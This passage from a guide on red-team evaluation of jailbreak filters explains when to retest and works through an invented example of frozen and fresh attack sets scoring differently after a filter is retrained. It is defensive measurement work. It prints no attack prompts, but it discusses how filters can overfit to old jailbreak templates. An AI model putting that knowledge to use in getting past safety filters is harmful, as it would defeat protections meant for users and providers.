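The record of each round should list the exact versions of the target model, filter, judge and attacker model, along with the system prompt, threshold, generation settings and date. If a provider doesn't disclose the filter version, the date is the best substitute. The table suggests when to test again.

| Event | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New target model, including a minor release | Both sets, plain requests and harmless prompts, with and without the layer |
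| Retrained filter or changed threshold | The same tests with the layer on |
| Changed system prompt | The full test, because new instructions can alter the model's response to a jailbreak |
| New published attack or confirmed success in live traffic | That attack, with variants and new goals |
| A month without a known change | A small sample of the frozen set, to detect an unannounced update |

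An intent analysis (IA) result also expires when the target model changes, because that model performs the analysis.

### When the frozen and fresh scores disagree

In this invented example, a tester builds a set of 200 templated prompts in January and freezes it. The provider retrains its filter in spring but keeps the same target model. In July, the tester runs the frozen set again, along with a new set of 200.

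| Test | ASR without the layer | ASR with the layer | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, original set | 60% | 24% | 40% |
| July, frozen set | 60% | 4% | 7% |
| July, fresh set | 62% | 25% | 40% |
| Plain requests, January and July | 5% | 1% | 20% |

The provider could truthfully say that the success rate of the January attacks had fallen by 83%. But someone using templates that were recent at the time succeeded about as often in July as in January. The steady rate for plain requests suggests that neither the target model nor the difficulty of the goals has changed much.

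The drop from 24% to 4% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The difference between 24% and 25% is well within chance, and with 200 goals in each set, the true change could be about eight points in either direction. The fresh score therefore shows no clear improvement, but it doesn't establish that the risk is exactly the same.

The retrained filter may have learned only the January templates, or it may have improved more generally while attackers improved by a similar amount. To find out, the tester can run July's fresh set against the January filter, if the provider has kept a copy. If the old filter lets 50% of those attacks succeed, retraining has halved the success rate of the new templates. If the old filter also lets about 25% succeed, retraining has added no visible protection against them.

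If the new filter also blocks harmless requests inside the frozen templates, it may have improved on the frozen set partly by blocking a writing style that some ordinary users share.
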